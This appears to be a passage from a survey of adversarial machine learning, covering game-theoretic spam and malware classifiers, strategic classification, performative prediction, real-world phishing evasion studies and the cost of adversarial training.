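Suppose half of all email is spam, and a message arrives that contains the word "agenda". Exactly this text makes up 0.5% of legitimate email and 0.1% of spam before any tampering, so an ordinary filter delivers it. The same text without "agenda" makes up 2% of spam. If a share $q$ of the spammers who wrote that version add the word, the left side of the comparison becomes $0.1+2q$, and the filter should block the message whenever $q$ is above 20%. The defender doesn't need to know whether the true share is 40% or 90%. (The numbers are made up for illustration.)

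Naveiro and colleagues tested the filter on Spambase with a simulated spammer who could add one word to each email. In a version of this test that Rios Insua and colleagues report, a standard filter classified 88.6% of emails correctly before the attack and 76.1% after it. The filter that modelled the spammer classified 91.9% correctly under attack, more than the standard filter did before the attack.

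Naveiro and colleagues' explanation makes this result less impressive. The simulated spammer lost so little by adding a word that it hardly ever left an email unchanged. Because the filter took this into account, it could be more lenient with emails that looked like unaltered spam. This advantage would shrink if real spammers often left their emails unchanged.

The method also helped in a malware experiment with 76 yes-or-no features, where attacks changed at most one feature. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) reports an accuracy of 68% without an attack. Under attack, accuracy was 52% without a defence and 66% with adversarial risk analysis. A defender who treated every possible original input as equally likely also scored 52%, so the gain came from modelling what the attacker wanted, not just from admitting uncertainty. The paper also extends the approach to larger models.

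Considering every possible original quickly becomes impractical. If a spammer could add or remove any of the 54 words in the Spambase test, each email would have about 18 quadrillion possible originals. For neural networks, the 2020 work therefore simulates attacks during training, using random step sizes and numbers of steps. This makes it a variant of adversarial training.

### Guessing the distribution

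One objection is that the defender has replaced a guess about the attacker with a guess about the distribution. Part of that distribution is particularly hard to estimate because the spammer's choice depends on what the spammer expects the filter to do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a distribution that favours no particular answer.

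In the main experiment, the attacker's true payoffs were the averages of the defender's distributions. Further tests covered wrong guesses by varying how likely the attacker thought each email was to be blocked, and accuracy stayed above 87% in every setting. When the attacker behaved almost exactly as a standard game would predict, a filter based on that game did about as well, and a defender who allowed for too much uncertainty did worse. These tests changed only one quantity and scattered it around the value the defender expected, so they give little evidence of how a defender would do if their whole picture of the attacker were wrong.

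In the insurance example, a rough guess about how many customers manipulate is much safer than false certainty. An insurer who expects half of them to manipulate, and chooses 0.43, has an error of at most 0.0074 whatever the true share, compared with 0.0943 for an insurer who is wrongly certain that everyone manipulates.

The insurer could also avoid guessing the shares by minimising the larger of the two errors, which gives a weight of about 0.473 and an error of 0.0054 for either kind of customer. Aghassi and Bertsimas studied games of this kind in 2006, with payoffs known only to lie within certain limits. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) examines another option, learning the distribution from observations. Learning works only if the defender sees enough attacks, and it is most likely to miss the successful ones.

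### When neither side sees the other's move

An email provider doesn't publish its filter's weights, so a spammer may have to write a campaign without knowing them. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models this as a game in which both players move at the same time, with a Nash equilibrium as the solution.

Brückner and colleagues consider this a sensible prediction only if both players know each other's costs, act rationally, and face a game with only one equilibrium. The insurance game with $c=1$ shows why the last condition matters. It has an equilibrium in which the insurer uses a weight of 0.5 and the customer reports 0.8, and another in which the weight is 2 and the report is 0.2. Both lead to the correct prediction of 0.4. But if the two players follow different equilibria, the insurer's prediction is either 1.6 (a weight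 of 2 and a report of 0.8) or 0.1 (a weight of 0.5 and a report of 0.2).

Proving that there is only one equilibrium turned out to be delicate. Brückner and Scheffer published a theorem on this in 2009, and Kanzow found a flaw in the proof the following year. The proof split a matrix into two parts whose eigenvalues all had positive real parts, and concluded that their sum had the same property. The following matrices show that this can fail:

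$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the left has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. (This example is not from the paper.) The three researchers then worked out corrected conditions, which depend on the losses, the penalties and the weights on individual emails.

If half the customers are honest and half are manipulative, the simultaneous game has an equilibrium at a weight of about 0.455, with an average error of 0.0046. An insurer that commits first can reduce the error to 0.0042 because it accounts for the extra misreporting that a larger weight encourages. The advantage is small, and in the spam experiments described earlier, the best Stackelberg filter also did about as well as the Nash model.

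Brückner and colleagues consider it pessimistic in most cases to assume that the attacker fully knows the filter. They recommend the Stackelberg model when the attacker can learn about the filter before acting, and repeated simultaneous games when the defender can keep retraining on the attacks it sees.

### Who adapts faster

A defender who retrains the model may be the follower rather than the leader. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that how quickly each side adapts determines the order of play. The model's owner leads if people adjust quickly to a model that rarely changes, but follows if the owner updates the model much faster than people change their behaviour.

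The paper also finds that both sides can benefit when the owner follows. In the insurance game with $c=1$, for example, if the insurer leads with a weight of 0.5, the customer reports 0.8. The quote costs the customer $0.4^2=0.16$, and the misreporting costs another 0.04. Now suppose the customer can change the report only once a year, while the insurer compares reports with actual costs every month and adjusts its weight. The insurer soon predicts 0.4 again for any nonzero report. Lying no longer lowers the quote, so the customer does best to tell the truth and saves the 0.04. The insurer's error is zero in both cases.

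This depends on the insurer learning the true costs quickly. A spam filter that gets reliable labels only weeks after a campaign can't act as a follower in this sense, however often its owner retrains it.

### Learning the reply from data

Strategic classification studies people who change their data to get a better decision, such as a loan or a university place. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game in which the decision-maker publishes a classifier and applicants then alter their features at a cost. For a class of costs they call separable, an efficient algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error. For general costs, they prove that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard. The decision-maker must know the cost function, a requirement Dong and colleagues later dropped.

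A defender can also retrain repeatedly without modelling the attacker. Suppose the insurer starts with a weight of 0.4 and refits it each month to the reports that the previous weight produced. With $c=1$, the new weight is $0.4(1+w^2)$, so the weight goes from 0.4 to 0.464, 0.486 and 0.495, and approaches 0.5. But if the insurer starts above 2, the weight grows without limit, because each increase leads to more misreporting and a still larger weight.

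*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this process for any model that influences its own future data. It proves that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't change too much when the model does. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. With half the customers honest and half manipulative, retraining settles at 0.455, the simultaneous equilibrium, rather than at the better commitment of 0.43. To find the better commitment, the insurer needs to estimate how reports change with the weight, the same derivative that the hypergradient requires.

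In security games, the defender can learn from records of past attacks. The usual method trains a model to predict attacks as accurately as possible, then computes the best patrols against that model. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) instead trains the model so that the resulting patrols do well. Errors that shift the patrols then matter much more than errors about targets the patrols would never visit. The paper reports higher payoffs for the defender when data are limited.

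### Changes that nobody can make

Most prediction games let the attacker move anywhere in feature space, even to points that match no real email. Attackers have even less freedom when they modify programs than when they modify emails. For example, a malware author can't switch off the feature "connects to the internet" if the program has to send stolen data somewhere.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions that a real attack on software must meet. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still work as intended, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive any cleaning the defender does before classifying the program. Even a change that meets these conditions often has side effects. For example, code copied from a harmless app to disguise malware also brings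 features that the attacker didn't choose.

These restrictions make attacks harder but not impossible. In the same work, malware disguised with code from harmless Android apps evaded both a well-known detector and a version designed to resist attacks. A feature-space model can therefore allow some changes that a real attacker cannot make, while a limit on the size of the change can exclude real attacks whose side effects alter many features at once.

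### How attackers evade real systems

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that most attackers use much simpler methods than researchers assume. One co-author works at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and helped describe Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The system checks first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for suspicious patterns of activity, and finally checks the content itself. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it. That makes it hard to compute a best response to the content classifier, the only layer that most prediction games include.

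To find out what attackers do, two of the researchers examined pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 of the 9,174 pages before they had 100 phishing pages that looked like deliberate evasion. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20), none of which requires knowledge of the detector's gradients.

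Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how an attacker made a given page. Their sample also includes only pages about which the detector was unsure, a limitation they don't discuss in the case study. A successful gradient-based attack aims to make the detector confident that a page is harmless, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. The study shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but not that sophisticated ones are rare.

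In a 2021 contest, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams managed all 70 evasions. The winners needed only 320 queries to the detectors, but they relied on expert knowledge of web pages. They finished on the last of 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did. A single contestant finished in 12 days with 608 queries, and another team used 9,982 queries that were probably automated. Models that measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, or by the distance an input moves, leave out most of this work.

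Research has concentrated on other cases. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% tested on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five of the papers ran experiments on a real system.

Attackers may use simple tricks because these still work. The head of AI at the security company Sophos told researchers that a criminal's main expense is building a tool that produces many varied attacks, rather than optimising any one of them. Attackers would have more reason to optimise if defenders blocked the simple tricks or if such tools became cheaper to build. Evidence from 2021 and 2022 can't show how far this has already happened.

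### When is it safe to assume a stronger attacker?

If the model allows every change that real attackers might make, including no change at all, a defender who minimises its own worst-case loss can't lose more in practice than in the model's worst case, whatever the attackers want and however much they know. The insurer's weight of 0.473 gives this guarantee for the two kinds of customer, but the weight of 0.707 doesn't, because it is the best reply to a determined manipulator and relies on the manipulation happening. In a general-sum game, preparing for a stronger attacker can therefore leave the defender worse off against a weaker one.

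The guarantee also fails if attackers make changes that the model leaves out. An image classifier trained against changes of up to 0.031 in each colour value has no guarantee against a phisher who crops a logo. The phisher is much less sophisticated than the modelled attacker, but cropping changes many of those values by far more than 0.031.

Even a valid guarantee has a price. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 7.9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images and 42.3 points more accurate on attacked ones. If a share $s$ of images is under attack and all errors are equally bad, the two networks do equally well when

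$$7.9\,(1-s) = 42.3\,s,$$

which gives $s$ of about 16%. Below that, adversarial training causes more errors than it prevents. If an error on an attacked image is ten times as costly as one on a clean image, the threshold drops to about 1.8%. (The calculation is not from the paper.)

The share of attacked images depends on the defence, because attackers who find that a network is easy to fool have a reason to attack it more often. A defender therefore can't rely on comparing the share measured today with the threshold.
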